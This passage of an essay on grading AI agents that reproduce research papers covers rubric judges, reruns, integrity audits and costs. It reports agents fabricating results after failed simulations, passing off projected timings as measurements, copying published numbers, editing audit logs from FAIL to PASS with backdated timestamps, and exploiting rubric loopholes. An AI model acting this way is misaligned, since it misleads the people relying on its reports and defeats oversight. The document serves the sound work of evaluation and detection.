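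These are good results, but they don't show that the judges can recognize working code. The criteria include whether the agent completed the task, used its tools properly and followed the project's rules. The records also include the output of commands the agent ran, so the judge often has evidence it wouldn't get from the code alone.

RuVerBench is more useful for deciding how to set up a judge. GPT-5.4 tended to be strict and the other two permissive, and on average a pair of these models shared only about a fifth of their errors. A second judge from another company can therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes. Asking the same judge three to five times and taking the majority verdict also helped, but more votes added little because the judge repeats its consistent errors. Grading four or five criteria in one call made every tested model less accurate on coding, often by more than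 ten points. This supports PaperBench's practice of grading each leaf separately.

A judge can reach a correct verdict for a mistaken reason. *Solver to System* (2026) tested models on programs that solve the differential equations used in scientific simulations. An expert checked 20 cases in which a model had correctly called a corrupted program invalid. In 4 of the 10 explanations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the expert found false statements about the code. The sample is tiny and the model is older, but the problem matters for any grader who sends the judge's reasons to an agent for repairs, because the agent could work for hours on a fault that isn't there and leave the real one in place.

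## How work that does not function earns rubric credit

A judge can read every file correctly and still give a good score to a submission that reproduces nothing. Many rubrics award points for things that don't depend on the experiment working, such as a description of the method, the structure of the code or the presence of the required files. An agent whose simulation has failed can usually supply all of these.

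### From a failed run to a complete set of files

Several PRBench tasks require data files in a fixed format, and Qiu and colleagues saw agents produce these files without a working simulation. The agent first writes plausible simulation code, which then crashes, runs too slowly or fails to converge. The agent then fills the required files by other means, such as a simplified formula, constants typed into a script or a curve fitted by hand, instead of looking for the cause of the failure. The files meet the format requirements, and their form does not show that the simulation never produced them.

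One task called for the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a method for computing the states of a chain of interacting quantum particles. DMRG builds up the chain in a warm-up stage, then sweeps back and forth along it to refine the result. The agent's code appeared to contain all the expected parts, including the loops for both stages. But the sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up, and the scripts that made the figures never used the simulation, instead drawing exponential decay curves from constants the agent had typed in. The data in several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

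The task instructions prohibited hard-coded outputs. Qiu and colleagues think that agents gradually lose track of such rules during a long session of coding and debugging. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, suggest instead that agents have learned to prioritize output that looks finished. They gave Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten machine-learning research tasks, and in eight it reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. This often happened after a runtime error or a missing dependency, and the agent made up results even when explicitly told not to. Both explanations are guesses from session logs. If agents lose track of the rules, repeating them late in the session should help, but a learned habit would probably need different training.

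### Code that runs and is wrong

Many of the failures in PRBench involved no invented numbers. The agent ran its own code in good faith, and the code was wrong.

In a task on susceptibility, the magnetic or electronic response of solids, the program had the right structure but lacked a factor of i, the square root of −1, in one term. Every value in the output array was "not a number", so the agent could not reproduce the figure. In a task on shaping very short laser pulses, the agent left out a call to fftshift, a function that puts frequencies in the order the next step expects. This moved the center of the pulse from time zero to −500 femtoseconds, outside the range the output covered, and the intensities in the file were effectively zero. The program also overestimated two other pulse parameters by factors of 20 and 62, so adding the missing call would not have been enough to fix it.

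Other agents replaced the paper's method with an easier one. A nuclear physics task required a calculation in which the particles and the forces on them determine each other, but the agent solved a simpler equation with a fixed force field. The overall binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the tolerance was 0.5 million. A grader who checked only the binding energies could have accepted this as a reproduction.

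Such errors are often silent. Qiu and colleagues found that the agents almost never worked backward from a strange output to its cause and rarely tested their code on a simple case with a known answer.

| What went wrong | PRBench example | What the agent can still submit | What exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code cannot finish | Oversized matrices fill the memory | Method description, code | Running the code |
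| Silent failure from a coding slip | Missing fftshift | Method description, code, full data files | Comparing the data with reference values |
| Silent failure from a simplified method | Fixed force field in the nuclear task | Method description, code, data files that are partly right | Comparing the values that depend on the missing part |
| Fabricated result | DMRG curves from typed-in constants | Method description, code, full data files | Finding out where the numbers in the files came from |

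A rubric that gives points for describing the method and writing the main components can give credit to the work in every row of this table. Judges often misread broken code, so a judge may also overlook the missing function call.

The difference between a silent failure and a fabricated result matters even when both get the same score. The laser program is a real attempt at the experiment, so someone who receives it can debug it. The curves in the DMRG figures would look the same whatever the simulation did. The difference depends on whether the reported numbers came from the experiment the agent said it ran, not on the agent's intentions, which a grader can't observe.

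### How often reported numbers are fabricated

The most detailed count comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, a later project with the same lead author as MLR-Bench. Its subjects are 144 AI-generated papers with code, some from automated research systems and some submitted to a conference for AI-written work. They report new research, not reproductions, so the rates may not carry over. A coding agent extracts the numerical results and figure labels from a paper, compares each with the code and any saved logs, and runs the experiment if it needs more evidence. The 6,978 claims received these verdicts:

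| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Verified | 50.0% |
| Unverifiable, because code or evidence is missing | 28.8% |
| Data fabrication: the code uses different data from those in the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication: the code carries out a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication: the reported value differs from what the code produced | 3.0% |

The last three add up to 21.2%, or 1,479 claims. However, FabScore counts any mismatch between paper and code as fabrication. Of the 1,174 experiment fabrications, 24.0% were incorrect formulas or metrics and 3.5% were bugs. These could well be silent failures, and they make up about a fifth of all fabrications. Simulated or hard-coded values replaced part of the experiment in 44.6% of the experiment fabrications, and made-up data replaced real data in 64.6% of the data fabrications. These clear substitutions total roughly 590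 claims, or 40% of all fabrications.

For example, one conference submission reported a success rate of 85.5% for its system, defined as the share of trials in which the system reached its goal. But the evaluation script produced this figure by adding random noise to a fixed rate of 85%, without running any such trials.

Of the 206 result fabrications, 85.9% (about 177 claims) conflict with saved logs or other files. These make up only 12% of all fabrications, so a program that compares reported numbers with logs would miss most fabrications. It might catch slightly more than 12%, because a claim with several faults is counted only under the earliest one in the workflow, so some claims in the other two groups may also conflict with the logs.

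Human reviewers confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that Claude Code had flagged in a sample of thirty papers, a precision of 98.6%. Nobody measured how many it missed, but Codex flagged 337 fabrications in the same papers, and the reviewers confirmed 270 of them. Unless the two agents divided the results into claims very differently, Claude Code missed nearly half of what Codex found. Chen and colleagues used Claude Code for the full set, so the 21.2% figure probably underestimates mismatches of all kinds.

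The rates also varied between systems, from 0.4% of claims for FARS, the newest system in the study, to 53.6% for MLR-Agent, a simple system from the MLR-Bench project. Better models and a more elaborate design may explain the improvement, but the systems worked on different problems, and some started from existing code.

Judges who read only the paper miss most of this. The conference's AI reviewers raised concerns about 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims in its papers, or 13.8%. Most of the reviews that caught something had noticed that a paper contradicted itself, and only 4.1% of them pointed to a mismatch with the code. In *MLR-Bench*, the judge could read the code and logs, and it found more invented results than the human reviewers, who mostly read the papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which auditors who saw only the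 manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing on a balanced set of cases. When they also had the files from the research process, they were right 81.5% of the time.

### What the points add up to

PRBench gives most of its weight to the data, which limits how much credit a failed experiment can earn. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, received the following scores, averaged over the tasks and three runs of each:

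| Dimension | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the method | 0.05 | 78 | 3.9 |
| Correctness of the code | 0.30 | 43 | 12.9 |
| Accuracy of the data | 0.60 | 21 | 12.6 |
| Completeness | 0.05 | 92 | 4.6 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 34.0 |

Suppose a grader has no reference data and has to leave out the third row. The remaining weights add up to 0.40, so the rescaled score is

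(3.9 + 12.9 + 4.6) / 0.40 = 53.5

Leaving out the data raises the score for the same work from 34 to 53.5. The scores of all six agents that Qiu and colleagues tested rise by between 11 and 20 points, and the order of the agents stays the same. A developer could still use these scores to compare agents with little loss, but someone who wants to know whether the physics came out right would be badly misled.

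PRBench is a form of rubric grading in which a model grades each task against an expert's criteria and looks for signs of fabrication. Unlike in code-only grading, the judge also receives the physicists' reference code and data, which the system copies into the container after the agent has finished. These data exposed the DMRG curves. The low scores are therefore evidence against grading without a trusted result, not against rubrics or LLM judges as such.

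The PRBench scores date from March 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. This kind of work is still hard for current models. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a separate set of 56 physics research tasks, reports a pass rate of 27.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent tested. That pass rate isn't comparable with PRBench's weighted average, so it doesn't show how Opus 5.5 would score on PRBench.

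### Adding points or requiring everything

The PRBench total is additive, so success in one dimension can make up for failure in another. Qiu and colleagues also report an all-or-nothing score, which gives a submission credit only if it scores more than 0.9 in all four dimensions. By that measure, the agent with 34 points and the one with 18 both got 0%.

Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EXP-Bench*, show more precisely where the credit disappears. They took 461 experiments from 51 machine-learning papers and gave agents the research question, an outline of the method and the authors' repository with the relevant scripts removed. An LLM judge first checks the agent's logs for violations such as fake data. It then scores the design, the implementation and the conclusion, and a separate program runs the code in a clean container. The table gives percentages for three models that used the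 same agent software, OpenHands:

| Model | Implementation score | Code runs | Suitable code that runs | Everything correct and code runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 20.3 | 15.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.0 | 33.2 | 14.9 | 0.4 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 19.5 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

More than a quarter of Nova Pro's code ran, but none of it carried out the required experiment. A successful run is therefore a poor criterion by itself, because a script full of placeholders can also finish. Kon and colleagues also found that agents using OpenHands often gave plausible answers without running the experiment, and still earned high partial scores for design and implementation.

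They then added the requirements in stages for the runs whose code they had executed. The average score was 20.6% with only the check for violations, 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, 0.4% when the implementation had to be correct too, and 0.2% when the code also had to run. Most of the drop came before the requirement that the code run. In these experiments, an agent that did one part well usually did another part badly, and averaging the scores for the parts hides this.

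In *MLR-Bench*, judges rate a paper from 1 to 10 on several qualities and give a separate overall score, which must reach 6 for acceptance. Papers written entirely by Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 7.75 for clarity, 7.10 for novelty, 5.50 for significance and 4.05 for soundness. The mean of those four is 6.1, which would be just enough for acceptance, but the average overall score was 4.70, so the judges evidently did not let good writing make up for unsound experiments. This result depends on the judge, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave papers by o4-mini an average of 2.0 for soundness and 2.2 overall, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same papers 5.6 and 5.7.

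Kon and colleagues nevertheless defend partial credit because, like the makers of other rubrics, they think developers need it to measure progress. Five of the seven combinations of model and agent software they tested scored exactly 0% on the strictest measure but between 10% and 26% on implementation. The failures behind each score also had different causes. Missing components accounted for 39.7% of the implementation failures, and a wrongly configured environment accounted for 29.4% of the failures in running the code.

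This is a good argument for publishing partial scores, but not for treating 53.5 or 34 as a degree of reproduction. One solution is to combine only the criteria that depend on each other. Kon and colleagues do this in the column for suitable code that runs, where a script gets no credit if it does the wrong thing or crashes. This combined score still separates Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 14.9% from o3-mini at 2.9%, although the two are almost level on the strictest measure. They also found that such combined scores were more stable than the separate scores for conclusions and for whether the code ran.

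### Criteria that never test the result

Weights and gates can't help if no criterion compares the submission with anything outside it. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in ComtradeBench, a test of whether agents can collect trade records from an unreliable online service. The agent must fetch every page, remove duplicates and submit the cleaned records with a short report and a log. A program scores the submission on a 100-point rubric, with 30 points for correctness and the rest for qualities such as completeness, efficiency and good logging.

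The researchers submitted three sets of files to the scoring program:

| Submission | Rubric score | Agreement with the true records (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 | 1.0 |
| Invented records with a consistent report | 0.987 | 0.0 |
| Empty data file with a well-formed report and log | 0.648 | |

The invented records scored exactly as much as the real ones because the points for correctness depended on whether the number of records matched the number in the agent's report. Nothing in the rubric compared the records with the true ones, even though the program that generates the test could supply them. In another trial, the researchers paired correct records with a report that contradicted them, and the score fell by 0.398. The rubric thus penalized an agent for misreporting correct work but not for inventing records, as long as the number of records matched its report.

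ComtradeBench doesn't test reproduction, and its grader is a fixed program rather than an LLM judge. An LLM judge might have flagged made-up record numbers as suspicious. But even a more intelligent grader can do little with a criterion that requires only that the report and the data agree, and reproduction rubrics can easily contain such criteria. For example, an agent can satisfy "The results table agrees with the write-up" by entering the same number in both.

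Rubrics written by models are especially likely to have gaps. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between missing criteria and criteria that are too vague. In their example of a missing criterion, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. In the example of a vague criterion, the rubric requires a definition of convergence without specifying what it should contain, so a wrong definition passes.

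One remedy is to test the rubric for loopholes before anyone uses it. One model writes an answer that is meant to meet every criterion and still be bad. If the answer gets full marks and a separate model confirms that it has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

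Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Counting ties as half, rubrics written in a single step scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time. Repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, which still leaves many errors. A version of the method that wrote trial answers without trying to fool the rubric reached 72.8%, so most of the gain came from the attempts to fool the rubric. The questions covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar subjects, and nobody seems to have tried the method on reproduction rubrics.

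The method is easy to apply by hand to the leaf classifier. An attacker could satisfy "accuracy close to 91.2%" with a script that prints the number. A better criterion would require the evaluation script to compute the accuracy from the trained network's predictions on the test photographs. The attacker might then train the network on those photographs, so the rubric would also need a criterion about the data split. Each change makes cheating harder, but someone has to think of the attack first.

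### Honest failure and plausible fakes

When the leaf photographs are missing, an honest report earns five of the ten points, and a fake that the judge accepts earns all ten. Catching the fake may not make honesty the better choice, because that also depends on how much the agent loses when caught.

Let h be the score for an honest report, f the score for a fake that succeeds, d the score for a fake that the grader detects, and p the chance of detection. Faking gives the higher average score when

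(1 − p) × f + p × d > h

which is the same as p < (f − h) / (f − d). The following table applies this to four ways of scoring the leaf classifier:

| Scoring rule | Honest report (h) | Successful fake (f) | Detected fake (d) | Faking pays if the detection rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive; a detected fake loses only the invented points | 5 | 10 | 5 | 100% |
| Additive; a detected fake loses everything | 5 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
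| The same, with 3 points for a correct explanation of the failure | 8 | 10 | 0 | 20% |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

Under both the first and last rules, an agent risks nothing by faking a result. Under the first, an agent caught faking loses only the credit it should never have had. The last, all-or-nothing scoring, is stricter about what counts as success, but it gives an honest failure zero, so an agent that can't succeed has nothing to lose by faking.

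Giving points for a correct explanation of a failure discourages fakes more than a harsher penalty could, because a detected fake can't score below zero here. ResearchFlow-Eval already gives most of the credit for a complete experiment with a negative result. But agents may learn to declare difficult targets impossible. Graders who reward such reports have to check them, for example by including some tasks with files deliberately removed, as Alizadeh and colleagues did.

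Reference data also reduce the credit given to crude fakes. Under the PRBench weights, an agent whose simulation failed can gain at most 5 points by supplying the missing files, and the other 60 depend on the numbers in them. The DMRG fabrication received almost no points for data accuracy. Reference data don't protect against an agent that copies the paper's own numbers into the files or substitutes a measurement that happens to match them.

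Training on such scores favors whatever scores well, so these odds matter even if an agent never calculates them. That may be why instructions have so little effect. SciIntegrity-Bench puts models in research situations designed to tempt them into misconduct. Removing the pressure to deliver a result reduced the rate at which they substituted synthetic data only from 57.1% to 55.6%, according to a summary of the test in the VeriLoop paper by Yang and colleagues.

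Not all models do this, though. When the VeriLoop researchers ran a Claude Haiku model on 21 scenarios from the same test, it completed 18 and avoided the trap in all 18, in several cases by openly declining to produce a result. Chen and colleagues propose using the fabrication rate from FabScore as a training signal, so that agents lose reward for invented results. This could work if the detector catches most kinds of fabrication, but training will reward any fabrications it misses.

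## Does a matching number show that the experiment was run?

An agent that faithfully trains the leaf classifier and an agent that copies the 91.2% figure from the paper can both submit a matching number. Rerunning the code may not distinguish them, because a script that prints a hard-coded value will print it on a clean machine too. Reruns can also lead graders to reject sound work.

### Matches without the measurement

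Even when a benchmark withholds the answers, an agent may be able to get them without running the experiment. Nadgir and colleagues describe a CORE-Bench question about the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which a common plotting library assigns colors. In another task, the links to the data were broken, so the agent searched the web for the paper's results and submitted one of them. It failed only because it chose a result for a different experimental condition.

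In ReproBridge-Bench, the agent can see the published number from the start. Wang and colleagues therefore count a result as a success only if it falls within the compatibility interval and passes an integrity audit. The audit checks code, logs and timestamps to see whether the value came from the specified experiment, and it covers five kinds of violation. The table applies each kind to the leaf classifier and shows whether rerunning the same script would expose it.

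| Violation | Example | Would a rerun expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a value without measuring it | 91.2% comes from the paper | Only if no script produces the number |
| Substituting the measuring instrument | The script estimates accuracy from the training loss | No |
| Altering an input to the correct formula | The script drops blurred photographs from the total | No |
| Choosing the result after seeing the values | The agent trains ten networks and reports the one closest to 91.2% | Sometimes, if a new run gives a different value |
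| Computing the wrong statistic | The script averages the accuracies of the two classes | No |

A rerun repeats whatever the script does, including any mistakes. Wang and colleagues add that two different procedures can have the same expected result, so even an exact match between average results wouldn't prove that the agent ran the right one.

### What the audit removed

The audit begins with a program that searches the records for signs of possible violations. A language model called the "Finder" then inspects the code and records and proposes specific violations. A second model session, the "Refuter", tries to overturn each proposal by checking the evidence, its effect on the measurement and what the task allowed. If the evidence is still contested, a panel examines it. The audit invalidates a result only if the violation belongs to one of the five classes, is supported by evidence at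 a specific place in the files, materially affects the measurement and survives the Refuter's checks, so an uncertain finding does not invalidate a result.

Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, was the main auditor, and Claude Opus 5 audited the same results for comparison. The table shows one evaluation of four models working from released code:

| Agent's model | Matches (of 1,029) | Invalidated by Codex | Invalidated by Claude | Success before audit | Success after Codex audit |
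|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 805 | 63 (7.8%) | 41 (5.1%) | 78.2% | 72.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 838 | 51 (6.1%) | 4 (0.5%) | 81.4% | 76.5% |
| Opus 5 | 961 | 43 (4.5%) | 0 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 869 | 173 (19.9%) | 119 (13.7%) | 84.5% | 67.6% |

The audit changed how the models ranked. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second on matching numbers alone but last after the audit, no matter which auditor did it. A developer who compared only the numbers would have picked the wrong model, because the models differ so much in how often they take shortcuts.

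Some of the matches that passed the audit were probably still wrong. Wang and colleagues rescored the results with an 80% interval, which is about 45% narrower than the 95% one. Faithful runs should lose about 16% of their matches (15 of every 95) as a result. Gemini lost 29%, while the other three models lost between 8% and 16%. A few papers could account for the excess, since results from the same paper tend to fail together, but the excess is what one would expect if many of Gemini's experiments were slightly off.

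Shortcuts were much rarer when the agents had less to repair. Wang and colleagues also gave them a prepared package for each paper, with corrected code, a working software environment, scripts to launch the experiments and a guide to the settings. Codex invalidated 39 of 3,859 matches (1.0%) from these packages, compared with 330 of 3,473 (9.5%) from released code. Average success after the audit rose to between 91% and 95%. Many of the shortcuts apparently replaced work the agents couldn't get to run, like the files that agents in PRBench filled in after a failed simulation.

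### Thirty-two seconds reported as 206

A match can mean little, as in the case of WBMM, a paper that presents a faster way to compute a type of layer used in image networks. Three of the tasks were to time an epoch, which is one pass through the training data. The execution records show times of about 32.5, 53 and 92 seconds, but the agent reported 206, 335 and 579 seconds.

The agent had timed a subset of the data and scaled the result up to a full epoch of 2,502 steps. The reviewers found that the files had changed 8 to 17 minutes after the process ended, and that the logs no longer matched the output captured during the run. A projection can be a reasonable estimate, but the agent presented its projections as measurements.

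The measured times were also inside the compatibility intervals, so the agent gained nothing by replacing them. An interval that contains both 32.5 and 206 seconds is almost useless for checking a claim about speed. A rerun could have exposed the substitution by giving a time close to 32.5 seconds, but only if the grader compared that time with the submitted log. A grader who compared it only with the reference value would have accepted the claim.

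### The language model returns as an auditor

The audit again relies on a language model's reading of the code, which comparing numbers was meant to avoid. But the model now looks for evidence that a particular run took place and produced the reported value, rather than predicting whether the code would work, as it must in code-only grading.

To see how well the auditors did this, two people checked 818 outcomes, which covered 409 tasks from eight randomly chosen papers, once with the released code and once with the prepared package. These included outcomes that neither auditor had flagged. Each reviewer recorded a judgment before the two compared notes and agreed on a label. They found 39 invalid outcomes.

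| Auditor | Outcomes flagged | Correctly flagged | Invalid outcomes missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 35 | 31 | 8 | 88.6% | 79.5% |
| Claude | 28 | 24 | 15 | 85.7% | 61.5% |

Both auditors wrongly flagged only four of the 779 valid outcomes, but they missed a fair number of invalid ones. With released code, 33 of the 409 outcomes (8%) were invalid, compared with 7 of the 380 (2%) that Codex passed. That is a large improvement, but outcomes from the same paper often share evidence, and eight papers are too few to estimate either rate precisely.

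Claude was also more lenient with some models than others. It invalidated about two thirds as many results as Codex for Gemini and Sonnet 4.6, but only 4 to Codex's 51 for Sonnet 5, and none to Codex's 43 for Opus 5. The Claude auditor was running Opus 5, so it may have overlooked shortcuts it would take itself, or the stronger models' violations may have been harder to recognize. Either way, it would be better to choose an auditor from a different company than the agent's.

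*RECLAIM* relies even more heavily on its auditor, which never repeats the experiment but can write its own scoring scripts and recompute a metric from the agent's saved outputs. For example, it could recalculate the leaf classifier's accuracy from a file of predictions, which would expose a wrong formula but not invented predictions. Three people graded 396 runs, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. Against their grades, the auditor's F1 for the verdict "reproduced" was 0.82. The PaperBench judge's F1 was similar, at 0.83, but that figure is for single rubric leaves, while an error by *RECLAIM*'s auditor changes the verdict on a whole paper.

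An auditor also depends on the accuracy of the records it reads. In one attempt to reproduce the paper by Kiyani and colleagues on weak and strong checks, Wang and colleagues found genuine scores alongside edited audit records, in which a "FAIL" had been changed to "PASS" and timestamps had been backdated. Ding and colleagues note more generally that a detailed record doesn't guarantee that the run happened as recorded.

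### What PaperBench hides from its judge

PaperBench's separate run can't reveal that a result is a constant written into the agent's script. The judge would also have trouble noticing this, because Starace and colleagues don't show it the source code when it grades result match leaves. It does see reproduce.sh, so it can catch a line there that prints 91.2%.

If reproduce.sh calls a training script that just prints the number, the run looks successful to the judge, which can't see the script's code. Hiding the code presumably stops the judge from crediting a result just because the code looks right, but it means that fakes have to be caught when grading the other leaves of the rubric.

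The judge never sees the source code together with the result files it produced, because even an execution leaf shows it only the code and the log. If the judge does notice that the training never happened, the submission loses only the points for that leaf, which is how a fake leaf classifier could keep 77% under the weighted formula.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, propose a stricter rule. Their system, ABE-Ralph, begins by writing down the data, components, comparisons and metrics that the paper's experiment requires. After the run it makes three checks, each scored 0 or 1, and multiplies them:

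V = V_quant × V_qual × V_struct

The first check requires a number close to the published one and a method that still beats the same baseline. The second tests whether the code's logic and the logs fit the paper's hypothesis. The third compares the code's structure with the reference method's. Code that lacks a required component therefore scores zero even if its number matches.

The rule responds to failures that Yu and colleagues saw in 30 reproduction runs. Agents silently cut datasets or training time, and replaced failed components with functions that looked up the answer. The team's system, ABE-Ralph, also restricts repairs. If a run exceeds the available memory, an agent might shrink the images from 256 to 64 pixels a side, which changes the experiment. ABE-Ralph lets the agent process fewer images at a time instead. The structural check is a sensible addition to a rerun, but it could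 reject a faithful program that organizes the same method differently.

### Sound work that fails the comparison

A few faithful runs fall outside the interval by chance and are rejected. The other false rejects come from a wrong target, a different machine or a faulty test.

ReproBridge-Bench's human runs screen out many wrong targets, but disagreements between paper and code are harder to remove. Agents searching for them reported 238, affecting 669 of the 1,029 tasks, including a learning rate ten times higher in the code than in the paper. People haven't checked these findings, and many of the contradictions may barely affect the results. When a contradiction does change a result substantially, the grader may reject an agent for following the paper or for following the code.

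Hardware matters most for measurements of speed. One paper in the benchmark, AuxiliaryMCMC, reports how much useful information a sampling method produces per second, which depends on how busy the computer is. Opus 5 succeeded on 18 of the paper's 19 tasks with the released code and on none with the prepared package. Hardware only partly explains the difference, because the agent also ran out of time and completed 55 of the 100 required rounds at each setting. One of its sampling runs also got stuck, which left three averages undefined. The agent chose not to repeat that run alone, because that would have meant selecting a run by its outcome. This was correct under the audit's rules, but the three missing values still counted as failures.

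A faulty test can reject far more good work than noise does. Fetanat's replay study included 257 short Python exercises from the MBPP set. The tests call a function by a particular name, but the instructions omit that name, so a correct program that uses another name fails. The base model solved 32 of the exercises (12.45%) within 128 attempts. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers, the model solved 204 (79.38%).

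With 128 attempts, the base model in that study solved 97% of all 421 problems according to the judge and 44% according to the tests. Substituting the new MBPP results would raise the tests' figure to about 85% and shrink the gap from 53 points to 12. Most of the judge's apparent leniency toward this model may therefore have been due to errors in the tests. The finding about invalid code is unaffected, because code that can't be parsed fails under any function name.

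Tests can also pass programs they should reject. An earlier scorer in the same project could define a test function without calling it, and so pass a program it had never tested. Fetanat's final version requires a success signal after the tests finish. It accepted all 421 reference solutions and rejected every bad program he tried, including ones that forged the signal.

### How manual review changed CORE-Bench

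The best-documented false rejects come from CORE-Bench, where correcting them helped raise Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. In late 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the Princeton team behind the benchmark that the model did far better in Claude Code than the team had reported, and that the grader was marking good answers wrong. The team spent three days checking. Besides the zero-width intervals, its account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, describes tasks that the agent had solved by a correct method the team hadn't anticipated. Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard now has a notice about the manual corrections and lists the benchmark as solved.

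Nobody had noticed these errors when the best agents scored around 20%. Suppose a grader rejects every wrong answer and 10% of correct ones. If 20 of 100 answers are correct, it rejects 82, only 2 of them by mistake. If 95 are correct, it rejects 14 or 15, about two thirds of them by mistake. So as agents improve, a larger share of their recorded failures are grading errors, and checking rejected answers by hand becomes more useful and less work.

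But rechecking just the rejected answers can only raise a score. Nadgir and colleagues later inspected logs of accepted answers too, and found the tasks that agents could answer without running anything. They also counted 15 tasks with errors. Seven had grading errors, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or faulty questions, and one had a wrong answer key, which gave the lowest value in a plot when the question asked for the highest.

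### How much a match should count

The value of a match as evidence depends on how often a match would occur without a faithful experiment:

odds after a match = odds before × (chance of a match if faithful) / (chance of a match if not)

Suppose a faithful run matches the published number 95% of the time, and a run with a large honest mistake matches 5% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds of a faithful run over such a mistake by 19. For a run with a small bug that still matches 85% of the time, the factor is only about 1.1. An agent that copies the published number always matches, so the factor is 0.95 and the match is no evidence against copying.

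If a rerun produces a matching number, the grader can conclude that the submitted code produces a value compatible with the reference and that a large honest mistake is unlikely. To conclude that the specified experiment produced the value, the grader also needs evidence of where the number came from, or a target that the agent couldn't have known.

The grader can create such a target by changing the input. If the grader shuffles the labels on the training photographs, a script that trains the leaf classifier should fall to about 50% accuracy on a balanced test set, while a script with a hard-coded result will still print 91.2%. This test wouldn't catch a network trained on the wrong photographs, so someone still has to read the code. A mismatch also needs checking, since the error may be in the target, the machine or the test.

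## What rerunning costs and what cannot be rerun

Grading a reproduction claim involves up to four costs. Experts first have to write a rubric or measure reference values. The agent's attempt then uses model calls and often hours of processor time, the rerun uses more processor time, and a person or a model has to read the results. These costs grow for different reasons, so a method that is cheap on one benchmark can be expensive on another.

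Few projects publish cost figures. Ding and colleagues cite an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), which found that papers on agent benchmarks disclose almost nothing about the cost of running the models. PaperBench and ReproBridge-Bench do publish theirs.

### The costs in PaperBench

Starace and colleagues estimated the costs of the attempt and the grading at early 2025 prices. The table's rerun and rubric costs are rough calculations from their other figures.

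| Expense | Cost per paper | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's attempt | $400 | Model calls by o1 over 12 hours |
| Rerun | About $0.25 | 5.5 minutes on one graphics processor |
| Judge, full rubric | $66 | Model calls by o3-mini |
| Judge, code only | $10 | Model calls by o3-mini |
| Human grader, full rubric | $1,200 | 12 hours at $100 an hour |
| Writing the rubric | About $4,000, once | 40 hours at $100 an hour |

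The rerun figure is probably too high because it uses the price of an H100, a much faster processor than PaperBench's A10. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that price for mid-October 2026. The rubric figure assumes 40 hours of work because Starace and colleagues say only that a rubric took "many tens of hours".

On these figures, the judge costs more than 200 times as much as the rerun. The judge rereads the paper and the relevant files for every leaf, which takes about 50 million input tokens per paper, or roughly 120,000 per leaf. The cost depends heavily on the model. Grading one paper in JudgeEval cost $8 with GPT-4o mini, $66 with o3-mini and $830 with o1, which was barely more accurate than o3-mini.

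The rerun is cheap mainly because the average script did so little in its 5.5 minutes. All the tested models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming either that they had finished or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. A script that crashes on a missing import or never starts the training takes seconds to rerun, but a complete submission would have to repeat every experiment in the paper. Even a rerun that reached PaperBench's 12-hour limit would cost only about $33 at the H100 price, but future submissions may need longer. Reruns therefore cost more as agents get better, while the judge still has the same number of leaves to grade.

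Code-only grading also saves only about 25 cents on the rerun, compared with $56 on the judge. The largest saving is on the agent's attempt. Starace and colleagues expect an agent that doesn't have to run its experiments to need about half the time, which would save $200. A grader who receives a finished submission doesn't get that saving, because the developer has already paid for the attempt.

A rubric's cost per submission falls as it grades more submissions. The 646 PaperBench runs come to about 32 per paper, so a $4,000 rubric costs about $124 per run, nearly twice the cost of the judge. Someone checking a single claim about a new paper would pay the full $4,000 for the rubric, so a rerun would be much cheaper unless the experiments are very large.

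### Experiments that run for hours

ReproBridge-Bench gives a better idea of the cost when agents do run the experiments. Wang and colleagues report how much each model's calls cost for all 36 papers, averaged over three evaluations. The agents worked from released code, and the figures include failed attempts.

| Agent's model | Model calls, 36 papers | Average per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | $3,165 | $88 |
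| Sonnet 5 | $1,726 | $48 |
| Opus 5 | $3,480 | $97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $392 | $11 |

Opus 5 cost the most because its tokens are more expensive, although it used the second-fewest, 3.0 billion compared with 8.5 billion for Sonnet 4.6. Gemini was by far the cheapest, but about a fifth of its matching results failed the integrity audit. Detecting those shortcuts adds to the grader's costs, which offsets some of the developer's savings.

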